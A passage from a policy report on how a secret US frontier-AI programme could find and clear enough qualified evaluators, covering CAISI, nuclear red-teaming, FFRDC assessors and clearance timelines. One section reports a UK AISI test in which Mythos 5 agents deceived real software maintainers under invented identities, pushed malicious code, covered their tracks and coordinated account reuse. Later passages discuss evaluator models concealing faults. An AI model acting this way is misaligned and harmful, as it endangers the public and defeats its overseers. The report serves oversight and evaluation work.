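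In 2026, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Evaluators in a government-owned programme would depend on the programme's managers for access, rather than on a company's cooperation.

### CAISI and its partners

CAISI has a longer public record than the new scheme and has testing agreements with five developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

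NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release and to work in classified environments. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) notes that officials do not block releases.

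Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards. With an unprotected version, evaluators can ask forbidden questions directly and spend the time saved judging the answers. The results show what someone could do after stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak. To learn how hard a jailbreak is to find, evaluators also have to attack the protected version.

CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies instead of employing its own for every danger. It chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the government set up in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the original members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of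 Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They jointly develop tests and run red-team exercises on nuclear, biological, chemical, cyber and other risks.

A secret programme could copy this arrangement, with a small permanent staff that calls in specialists as needed. However, membership of a taskforce evidently did not guarantee access to every model. In April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had access to an early version of Mythos but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

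Outsiders can judge CAISI's competence partly by checking its published tests of DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. Such evidence may become scarcer. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He asked for publication to continue "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) shortly before late October.

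Private contractors can help without seeing a secret model. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, has worked with CAISI since 2025 on DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship.

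Scale keeps the questions private so that developers' models cannot learn them in training and inflate their scores. A secret programme could divide the work in the same way. Chemists without clearances could write the questions, and cleared staff could put them to the classified model. The chemists would not learn the results, so they could not improve the questions based on the model's answers. But the programme would benefit from their knowledge without clearing them first.

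### Testing for nuclear-weapons knowledge

Nuclear red-teaming provides the best evidence that cleared evaluators can do something the public cannot. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

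An uncleared physicist could often tell whether a model's instructions for building part of a bomb were plausible, but much of the information needed to judge whether the part would work is classified. A weapons scientist knows the correct answer and can distinguish dangerous detail from plausible errors. The questions can be sensitive too, because a well-chosen one reveals which step weapons designers find difficult. The tests therefore require cleared evaluators and a computer system approved to store the questions.

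After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's staff use it, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier that labels conversations automatically. To test the classifier without exchanging classified information or users' data, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts and the NNSA compared the classifier's scores with the correct labels. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

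In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were the 5.2% of concerning prompts it missed, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been concerning (0.73 × 5.2% gives the overall error rate of 3.8%). If there were 300 prompts, for example, only about 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms on 80 prompts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%, which would be a serious problem in a product where nearly all conversations are harmless.

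When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some users' conversations that were only about current affairs. Anthropic found that a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The NNSA's scientists had supplied knowledge that the public lacked, and ordinary users then supplied conversations that neither the scientists nor the company had thought to include in the test. A secret programme would have plenty of expert knowledge but far fewer of these unanticipated conversations.

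The collaboration also produced a safeguard that Anthropic could put into its product while the underlying knowledge stayed classified. Anthropic has described the classifier and its scores, but not what the red-teamers learned about the models' own nuclear knowledge, so the public cannot judge how dangerous the models were.

Cleared evaluators are better suited to nuclear weapons than to most other subjects, because the government has controlled knowledge of weapons design since the 1940s. But many of the best biologists and security researchers work in universities and companies. There are also no classified answers to check a model's alignment against. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model would deceive its operators gains little from state secrets, though access to the model's training records would help a lot.

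### A government evaluator at work in Britain

Britain's AISI is a useful comparison because it combines government employment with broad expertise in AI. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), and its staff go through government security vetting. Developers give it access to versions of their models that the public cannot buy. Unlike the American scheme, it also studies alignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes some of its methods for doing so, which other researchers can criticise or reuse.

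AISI's cybersecurity test of July 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, shows what such a body can find and how it can go wrong. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent tries to complete a hacking task. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

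In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These numbers are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

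In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers and, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone, invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

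AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when data began leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Outsiders also helped contain it. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

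Several of AISI's decisions contributed. In some runs, mistaken instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task as intended. The instructions also did not forbid it to use the internet for attacks or to deceive people, because AISI had assumed that a model with alignment training would not need to be told. The mistaken instructions cannot be the whole explanation, since some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also said it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

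According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI responded by searching about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. It promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and said it intended to have METR independently review the incident. It published its account within about ten days of the discovery.

Private evaluators have made comparable mistakes. The four earlier incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems all happened in tests built by one outside partner. According to Anthropic, the partner told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Working for the government or being commercially independent therefore does not ensure that an evaluator can contain a capable agent, and those running a secret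 programme should examine a candidate's engineering as closely as its clearances.

A classified laboratory would probably keep its test machines off the internet. This would prevent the model from attacking strangers and keep the tests from revealing its existence. But Mythos 5's deception of real people was discovered because the agent could reach them. Evaluators without internet access would have to simulate maintainers, websites and other agents well enough that the model treated them as real, and recent models are increasingly likely to treat their environment as a possible simulation.

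### Federal research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, has proposed a way to bring more evaluators into the scheme under Executive Order 14409. In the Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu recommends that the Defense Department designate qualified FFRDCs as third-party assessors. The centres would check the evaluations before the federal agencies made the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and government officials decide whether to authorise it.

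The proposal names four centres:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University

All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have relationships with the agencies that run the scheme. Their agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not depend financially on the companies whose models they would assess. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

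Liu concedes that another layer of assessment would take time and resources, but calls this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Having buildings and clearances in place would help, since both are slow to obtain. Having engineers under contract would help less, because they are presumably busy. The order provides no new money, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so the centres would have to drop other work unless Congress or their sponsors paid for more staff.

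Setup and reporting would also reduce the time available for testing. If a centre took five days to get the model running and another five to write its report, only 20 of the 30 days would be left for testing. This would matter much less in a secret programme, because the centres could start during training and stay for as long as the model was in use.

The case for their independence would weaken, however. An FFRDC has little reason to please OpenAI or Google but a strong reason to please its sponsor. If the Defense Department ran the secret programme, a centre it sponsors would be assessing the work of its main customer. A centre sponsored by a different department would be a safer choice.

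The four centres would probably be strongest on cybersecurity and on checking whether engineers had run a test properly. It is less clear whether they could match the best alignment researchers. Liu's proposal fits the existing scheme well because that scheme measures cyber capability, but a secret programme that relied on these centres alone could be just as narrow.

### Independent bodies and the programme's own red team

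METR and similar organisations could supply much of the missing expertise. They study how AI agents behave when working on their own, and they have experience questioning developers' evidence. METR's request for transcripts led Anthropic to discover an incident that its first search had missed, and AISI chose METR to examine its own failure in July. Their staff are also free to leave and criticise a project in general terms, although a clearance would limit what they could disclose.

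The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by companies or by assessors the companies select. This is slightly overstated, because CAISI and AISI also test models. But both need the developers' consent, and a developer can usually choose which private evaluator to invite. A secret programme could also pick assessors it expected to be agreeable. An organisation that had already published unwelcome findings about other developers would be more useful to it.

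Independent evaluators would probably have to work in somebody else's secure building, on equipment they did not control. A national laboratory or a defence FFRDC could provide the space and handle the classified work. The evaluators could then concentrate on designing experiments and interpreting the results, where they have an advantage.

The programme's own red team could read training logs, watch the model develop and test every new version without waiting for an outside body to arrange access. But of all the evaluators, its members would be the most likely to share the engineers' assumptions, and they would work for the same managers, who could overrule them as OpenAI overruled its testers.

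A programme can get less biased results from an internal team by controlling what the team knows. When Anthropic first used the nuclear classifier on real conversations, its own red-teamers were running routine attacks without knowing the classifier was there, and it correctly flagged their prompts. Because they had not adapted their attacks to it, this was a fairer test of how the classifier would handle an unsuspecting user. It was less informative about an attacker who knew of the classifier and was determined to get round it, so a programme would need to run both kinds of test.

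A secret programme should start with national-laboratory scientists for nuclear weapons, because nobody else can judge the answers. The NSA is similarly well placed to judge advanced hacking, though an FFRDC should check its work. To test for deception and other alignment failures, the programme would need its own red team, with access to training records, working alongside independent researchers from places like METR. CAISI would be a natural coordinator because it already brings agencies together and has tested models from five competing developers.

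This arrangement would still be poor at catching faults outside the recognised categories of danger. For example, none of these bodies has a specialist whose job would have been to notice that a chatbot was flattering people. Some places on the team should therefore go to people with no background in weapons, hacking or AI safety, such as social psychologists, even though their access would be the hardest to justify under need-to-know rules.

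## Recruiting enough experts of enough different kinds

The agencies, laboratories and non-profits that might supply cleared evaluators would recruit from much the same group of people, and so would the secret programme. There is no official count of the people in the United States who can test a frontier model well, so a planner has to estimate the number, then subtract non-citizens, people who would refuse vetting and secrecy, and people who already work for the programme.

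### How many are citizens

The best figures on citizenship are in *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers*, a table from NCSES, the federal centre for science and engineering statistics, that breaks down the 2023 doctoral workforce by field.

| Field of doctorate | Employed in the US | US citizens | Native-born citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information sciences | 36,350 | 68% | 36% |
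| Mathematics and statistics | 38,500 | 79% | 52% |
| Physics | 43,050 | 83% | 53% |
| Microbiology and immunology | 25,400 | 91% | 72% |
| Research and experimental psychology | 27,200 | 95% | 85% |

A citizenship rule would exclude about a third of the computer scientists but only a twentieth of the research psychologists. So a programme that wanted a few psychologists would have plenty of eligible candidates, and the rule would most restrict its choice of AI specialists.

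A doctorate in computer science is only a rough measure of the ability to test AI. Most people with one have probably never tested a frontier model, and many good testers have a doctorate in another field or none at all. But other sources also show that the field is very international. The AAU, an association of research universities, quotes a National Science Board estimate that 57% of doctoral-level computer and mathematical scientists working in the United States in 2023 were born abroad. Combining the computing and mathematics rows of the NCSES table gives 56%.

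The field's top researchers may be even more international. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 31% earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, 11% in Europe and 11% in India. Where someone earned their first degree is only a rough guide to where they come from, and it does not show their current citizenship.

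Sheehan and Zhuang then traced the 100 researchers in the sample who had studied in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had left for Chinese ones. Many of the 87 may now be citizens and therefore eligible for a clearance. Vetting could still be harder for them than for their colleagues, because investigators consider an applicant's relatives and financial interests abroad. Some might not apply. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

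Younger experts are less likely to be eligible. ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* (2025) reports that people on temporary visas earned 58% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, while citizens and permanent residents earned 37%. A programme that recruited only citizens would therefore tend to have an older team, even though many of the people with the most hands-on experience of recent models are probably young.

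### The exception for non-citizens

Non-citizens cannot hold a US security clearance, but a contractor can request a Limited Access Authorization to let them see some classified information. Federal regulations for contractors, published online in the eCFR, allow this only in rare cases, when the person has unusual skills that a particular contract urgently needs and no citizen who holds or could get a clearance is readily available.

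The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, explains how the exception works in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. A senior official responsible for the contract must endorse the request, and the contractor needs either an export licence or a written decision that the government may disclose the information. The applicant goes through the type of investigation used for Top Secret clearances but can see nothing above Secret. The authorisation covers one project and ends with it.

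Even someone who gets through this process cannot see several kinds of information, including intelligence, nuclear-weapons data, and anything that US officials have not approved for release to the person's own country. A British alignment researcher could test a model classified as Secret if officials had agreed to share the relevant information with Britain. An equally skilled Chinese citizen would need the same approval for China, and keeping the information from China is a main reason for having a secret programme. Neither could take part if the programme classified its model as Top Secret.

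NATO has a separate route for citizens of member states, but it covers only NATO's classified information and a specific NATO contract. A formal agreement between governments might be a better way to use foreign experts. Staff at Britain's AISI, for example, already have British vetting and experience with unreleased models. The programme would still have to be willing to share its secrets with an ally.

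### Four million clearances

The United States has plenty of people with clearances. In its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 4,243,937 people eligible for access to classified information in October 2019. About 2.95 million of them had access, and the rest could receive it if their work required it. Nearly 1.4 million were eligible at the Top Secret level.

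ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, lists that report as the most recent public one. Later figures count slightly different groups. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that about 5.4 million people were eligible for classified access or other sensitive posts in October 2022. GAO also found that 63% of the 305 clearance statistics it checked were inaccurate or incomplete. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) gives about 4.18 million people under continuous vetting, which uses automated checks for signs that someone has become a security risk. DCSA's then director gave reporters a similar figure, "roughly four million", in December 2024, according to Defense One (2025).

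These totals do not show how many cleared people know anything about AI. If one in a thousand of those eligible at Top Secret in 2019 could test a frontier model well, there would be about 1,400 of them, or about 140 if it were one in ten thousand. Growth in the cleared population does not help much either. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, published in 2026, attributes recent growth in the Pentagon's share to the hiring of military personnel and federal law-enforcement officers. The count also includes people who have left their jobs but remain eligible.

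Contractors cannot prepare for a shortage by getting people cleared early, because the rules in the eCFR forbid building up "a cache of cleared employees" and require a contractor to establish that access is essential to a classified contract before requesting it. Contractors can request access for consultants as well as employees, so a laboratory with a contract to test the model could bring in a university researcher part-time, but the wait for a clearance would start only after the contract was in place.

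### An estimate of the pool

Experts' willingness to do this work is even harder to measure than their ability. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* acknowledges that "many otherwise qualified candidates" have given up on government work because of the vetting process, but gives no number. The council oversees vetting reform, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. AI researchers would also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept that they might never publish their best work. For academics who need publications to get a job, that could be a bigger deterrent than the background check.

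The table below combines the available figures with guesses. Only the high estimate of citizenship comes directly from data.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the US able to test frontier models well | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Assumption |
| Share who are US citizens | 40% | 55% | 68% | NCSES for the high figure; the others assume a younger group |
| Share of those who would accept vetting and secrecy, and pass | 10% | 25% | 40% | Assumption |
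| Share of those not already working for the programme | 50% | 70% | 80% | Assumption |
| Available evaluators | 40 | About 480 | About 2,200 | The four rows above multiplied together |

In the middle case, the programme employs about 200 of the roughly 690 willing and eligible people, consistent with Aschenbrenner's forecast of a few hundred core researchers. The programme would probably also get first choice of them, since it could offer the chance to build the model.

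The low and high cases are both unlikely, because each would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. Even the high case falls far short of the ten thousand outside researchers Kokotajlo wants. At the middle case's percentages, recruiting ten thousand would require starting with about 104,000 able testers, nearly three times the number of computer science doctorates in the NCSES table.

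If the citizenship rule were relaxed so that every non-citizen in the middle case became eligible, and they were as willing to join as the citizens, the total would rise from about 480 to 875. Raising the share of willing citizens from 25% to 50% would add slightly more people, and the programme could try to do that through better pay, part-time contracts and a promise to let people publish whatever was not secret. Excluding non-citizens matters more for the team's variety than for its size.

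### Why similar evaluators miss the same faults

A simple calculation shows how much variety could matter. Its inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for evaluators of a secret model.

Suppose each evaluator has a 1% chance of finding a particular fault, independent of the others. The probability that 200 evaluators all miss it is 0.99^200, or about 13%. With 400 evaluators, it falls below 2%.

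Assuming that evaluators find faults independently is optimistic, because some faults are easy for anyone with a certain training to spot and others are hard for everyone who shares that training. The beta-binomial model is a standard way to allow for this. It keeps the average chance of spotting a fault at 1% but lets the true chance vary from fault to fault, following a curve called a beta distribution. The amount of variation depends on the correlation between two evaluators' results, which is 0 if one person's success doesn't change the chance of another's and 1 if they always find and miss the same faults.

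A correlation of 0.05 means that when one evaluator finds a fault, the chance that a second will also find it rises from 1% to about 6%. Because the average chance across all faults is still 1%, many other faults must be much harder to find. For about half of all faults in this model, an individual evaluator has less than a 0.1% chance of finding each one.

The beta distribution has two parameters. To get them, divide 1 by the correlation and subtract 1, which gives 19, then split the 19 in proportion to the average chances of finding and missing a fault. This gives 0.19 and 18.81. The probability that all *n* evaluators miss is then

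18.81/19 × 19.81/20 × 20.81/21 × … × (17.81 + *n*)/(18 + *n*)

The first fraction is the first evaluator's 99% chance of missing the fault. The second is slightly larger, because a first miss makes it more likely that the fault is hard to find. After 199 misses, the two-hundredth evaluator has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. Multiplying the first 200 fractions gives the chance that all 200 evaluators miss it, which is about 62.5%, nearly five times the figure for independent evaluators.

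If the blind spots of two 200-person groups are unrelated, the probability that both groups miss is 0.625 × 0.625, or about 39%.

| Evaluators | Chance that all of them miss the fault |
|---|---|
| 200, independent | 13% |
| 200 of one background | 62.5% |
| 400 of one background | 55% |
| Two groups of 200 with unrelated blind spots | 39% |
| 10,000 of one background | 30% |
| Three groups of 200 with unrelated blind spots | 24% |

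Adding 200 similar people lowers the chance of a miss by about seven percentage points, while adding 200 with unrelated blind spots lowers it by about 23. The programme would need roughly 2,600 people from a single background to bring that chance down to 39%, more than the high estimate of the whole pool. Three varied groups totalling 600 people would be less likely to miss a problem than 10,000 people of one kind.

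The size of this advantage depends on the inputs. With a correlation of 0.01, the original 200 would miss the fault only 33% of the time, so there would be less to gain from variety. People from outside AI might also be worse at testing models. But if the second group had an average chance of only 0.5%, and the correlation within it was still 0.05, the two groups would both miss 49% of the time, which is still better than the 55% for 400 similar people. The most optimistic assumption is that the groups' blind spots are unrelated. A fault that appears only after months of use would be hard for every group, so real results would probably lie between 39% and 55%.

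The same calculation weakens the case for admitting a huge crowd whose members all think alike. Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers would be much more useful if they included economists, doctors and lawyers as well as machine-learning specialists.

Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project distinguishes several kinds of misalignment, and detecting them would take different skills. A system might have acquired the wrong goals, or goals that hold up in training but fail in new conditions. People who understand training are well placed to look for both. A system might also have exactly the goals its makers intended, but with harmful effects they did not foresee. Kokotajlo compares this to the unintended consequences of complicated contracts and constitutions, so a lawyer might see the problem sooner than an engineer would. A system might also reflect its makers' vices, such as vanity or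 recklessness. Evaluators who share the makers' outlook could easily miss this, even without any loyalty to a shared employer.

Having groups work separately at first could preserve some of this variety. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a centralised project give each line of safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed. The teams would meet regularly to compare results. Each group of evaluators could likewise test the model and write down its findings before seeing anyone else's. If everyone discussed the model first, 200 people with different backgrounds could end up looking for the same few faults.

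### What a screened crowd found at the Pentagon

In 2016 the Defense Department tried something between a small expert team and full public access. It ran Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. According to the department's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016), 1,410 participants attacked five of its public websites between 18 April and 12 May and sent in 1,189 reports, the first after 13 minutes. The department judged 138 of the reports valid and unique.

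The participants were Americans, according to *'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws* (2016), and HackerOne, the company that ran the contest, was able to hire a private firm to do background checks. These checks were much lighter than a clearance investigation. *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, by USDS, the federal technology unit that supported the project, adds that the department had not found the 138 flaws in its earlier penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

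The programme cost $150,000, or just under $1,100 per flaw, and about half the money went to the hackers. The department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million, but it did not commission one, so nobody knows how many of the flaws a well-paid firm would have found. USDS describes the $150,000 as the cost of the contract, which suggests that the figure excludes the time of the government staff who stood by to fix the problems.

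Only 250 people, or 18% of the participants, submitted a report, and 12% of the reports were both valid and new. The number of useful testers was therefore much smaller than the crowd, and somebody else had to do a lot of sorting. HackerOne's platform removed duplicates and other noise, and checking whether a flaw in a website is real is fairly easy. Sorting reports about an AI model would be harder. If a tester complains that a model seems manipulative, someone may have to run hundreds of conversations to check.

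Hack the Pentagon is good evidence that a lightly screened crowd can be varied enough to find what specialists have missed. It is weaker evidence about classified systems, because the websites were already public, so participants learned no secrets by looking at them. A secret programme could not show its model to 1,400 people after only a quick background check.

If an organization planned to protect a secret model with filters, it could put the same filters around an ordinary commercial model and let a screened crowd attack them. The crowd would learn little about the secret model, though some of the faults it found might not carry over.

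The programme could also run a contest for people who already have Top Secret clearances, whatever their job. An army doctor, a tax investigator and a satellite engineer might each spend a week trying the model on problems from their own work. Few of them would count as able testers in the estimate above, but they would bring some of the unplanned variety that ordinary users provide. Managers would have to interpret need-to-know broadly and settle whether government employees could receive prizes, a legal question that came up in 2016.

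### Whether AI agents could fill the gap

AI agents would avoid much of the recruitment problem. They have no citizenship, need no background investigation, and can work inside the programme's own secure building. A programme short of evaluators could run thousands of them at once.

AI agents are most promising where people have already defined the fault, as with the cheating that Vaid's AI reviewer almost always caught. They can also review far more material than people can, such as the hundreds of millions of transcripts in Anthropic's wider search for incidents. But more agents would not have found the incident that Anthropic's first search missed, because that search left out the transcripts that recorded it.

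Copies of one model are also likely to share many more blind spots than people with similar training. Suppose the correlation between copies is 0.5, and each has the same 1% average chance of finding a fault. By the same calculation as before, 200 copies would all miss it about 94% of the time, and 10,000 copies about 91% of the time, so running more copies this similar adds very little. The correlation is again a guess. Different instructions might lower it, and a strong model could have a much better average chance than 1%.

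Using models from several developers should help more, because their behaviour can differ greatly, as it did in Vaid's study. The study also gives a reason not to let AI evaluators see one another's work too early. If one agent wrongly passed a model as safe and the system accepted its verdict, other agents might copy it.

Choosing a model to act as evaluator is difficult in a secret programme. The most capable one available might be the secret model itself, or a similar model trained in the same way. If that training had produced a hidden fault, the evaluator could have the same fault and might miss or conceal it. A commercial model would be more independent but perhaps too weak to understand what it was testing. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board to approve firm limits on the authority of automated researchers, with closer oversight as they speed up the work. A sensible limit would be to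 let agents flag possible faults and collect evidence, but never clear a model for use.

People would then have to judge what the agents found, so experts would still be in short supply. If agents produced 10,000 reports and each took an hour to check, checking them would occupy five people for a year. At the rate of valid reports in Hack the Pentagon, about 8,800 of those hours would go on duplicates and false alarms. Agents could do some of the sorting too, but they would be most likely to discard a real fault when it looked unlike anything they had been trained to recognise.

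## Clearing evaluators in time to test a model

Experts who are willing and eligible to test a classified model still have to wait for a clearance. For contractors' employees, the average wait for Top Secret is now about eight months. The scheme under Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it, so a sponsor who starts the clearance process when the model arrives is far too late.

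### From sponsor to compartment

A government agency, or a contractor with classified work, has to sponsor a candidate for a clearance, who then fills in a long questionnaire. Officials at five agencies told GAO that people usually need three to ten days for the form, and another two to five if they have to correct it. Incomplete paperwork or missing fingerprints can cause longer delays. The Performance Accountability Council puts the average delay at 12.5 days when investigators reject a case and send it back, though this happened to only 2.9% of cases between April and June 2026.

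The next step is the background investigation. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, investigators run credit and record checks, verify past jobs, degrees and addresses, and interview the candidate and the candidate's friends, neighbours and colleagues. They have much more to verify for an academic who has lived in four countries than for someone who has spent a career in one town.

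Adjudicators then use the findings to decide whether to grant access to secrets, weighing matters such as debts, drug use and foreign influence. An official told NISPPAC (2026), a committee where agencies and contractors discuss industrial security, that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. A secret programme would therefore probably lose far more experts because clearance took too long or they chose not to apply than because they were rejected.

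The next step is admission to a compartment. For intelligence compartments, the sponsor has to nominate the person separately. Contractors complained at the same NISPPAC meeting that this nomination process was inefficient and that the military departments had done nothing about it for more than a year. An Air Force pilot had cut processing times by 60% to 80%, which suggests that much of the delay was avoidable. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers on a job board for cleared workers, that no published figure measures how long these decisions take. That makes it hard to plan for evaluators who need a model's training records.

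Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph and a psychological or medical examination. The NSA may do its own investigations instead of relying on DCSA, as GAO noted in its February 2026 testimony on DCSA's computer systems. An evaluator who joined the NSA could therefore go through a different process from one who worked for a defence contractor.

The Energy Department has its own clearances, called L and Q, for the nuclear-weapons laboratories. They control access to Restricted Data, the legal category that includes weapons design. In its account of the government's new investigation tiers, GAO groups L with Secret and Q with Top Secret, so a Q clearance requires much the same investigation as a Top Secret one. This should make it easier for weapons scientists to join a programme run by another department. But that department would still have to accept the Energy Department's decision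 and admit the scientists to its own compartments.

### Five figures for one process

Published times for getting a Top Secret clearance range from under two months to a year, mostly because the figures measure different things.

| Time | Whose cases | What it covers | Cases included | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 days | Those DCSA investigates | Investigation only | Fastest 90% | January to March 2026 |
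| 205 days | Whole executive branch | Start to finish | Fastest 90% | October to December 2025 |
| 227 days | Contractors | Start to finish | Fastest 90% | October to December 2025 |
| 243 days | Contractors | Start to finish | All | Latest reported in 2026 |
| 9 to 12 months | Applicants to intelligence agencies | Whole vetting process | Overall average | Undated |

The 57-day figure is the least useful for planning. It excludes the application, the adjudication and the slowest tenth of cases, and it may be wrong. The Performance Accountability Council published it as the average "by the end of the quarter", but three months later gave 90 days for the same quarter, also for the fastest 90%, without explaining the change. The first figure may have covered only the last few weeks of the quarter. For April to June 2026, the council reports an average of 67 days for the fastest 90% and 82 days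 for all cases, so including the slowest cases added 15 days.

The 205-day figure comes from a Performance Accountability Council supplement and covers all three phases. The council has since reported 148 days for January to March 2026 and projected about 146 for the following quarter. These averages mix government employees with contractors, who seem to wait longer. In the last quarter of 2025, ClearanceJobs reported 227 days for contractors, 22 more than the government-wide figure on the same basis.

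Staff of an independent testing organisation would probably count as contractors, so the 243-day average is the best starting point for them. ClearanceJobs breaks it down into 20 days for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication. DCSA left the slowest cases out of the earlier 227-day figure but not out of this one, so the two are not directly comparable.

These figures may not be accurate to the nearest week. GAO analysed 42 timeliness statistics from the spring of 2024 and found 36 (86%) inaccurate, 14 of them by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from the way DCSA calculated averages for the fastest 90% of cases. It was supposed to remove the slowest 10% of cases overall, then average each phase across the remaining cases. But it also removed the slowest 10% within each phase.

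DCSA's mistake always made the process look faster than it was. Suppose ten candidates each spend 100 days in investigation and 30 in adjudication, except that one person's investigation takes 300 days and another's adjudication takes 130. The correct method drops the first person, whose case took longest overall, and the other nine average 41 days in adjudication. DCSA's method would also drop the second person from the adjudication figures, lowering that average to 30 days.

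DCSA told GAO that it had corrected the method for data from October 2024 on, so this error should not affect the figures in the table. GAO also looked at only seven agencies in one quarter, so 86% is not an error rate for all clearance statistics. But GAO still lists all four of its recommendations to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as open, including one to set up a proper process for checking agencies' data. The council's unexplained jump from 57 to 90 days is another reason for caution.

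### An expert nominated on 1 March

Suppose a contractor nominates a specialist in industrial control systems on 1 March 2026, and her case takes the average time. Initiation lasts until 21 March and the investigation until 26 June. Adjudicators approve her on 30 October.

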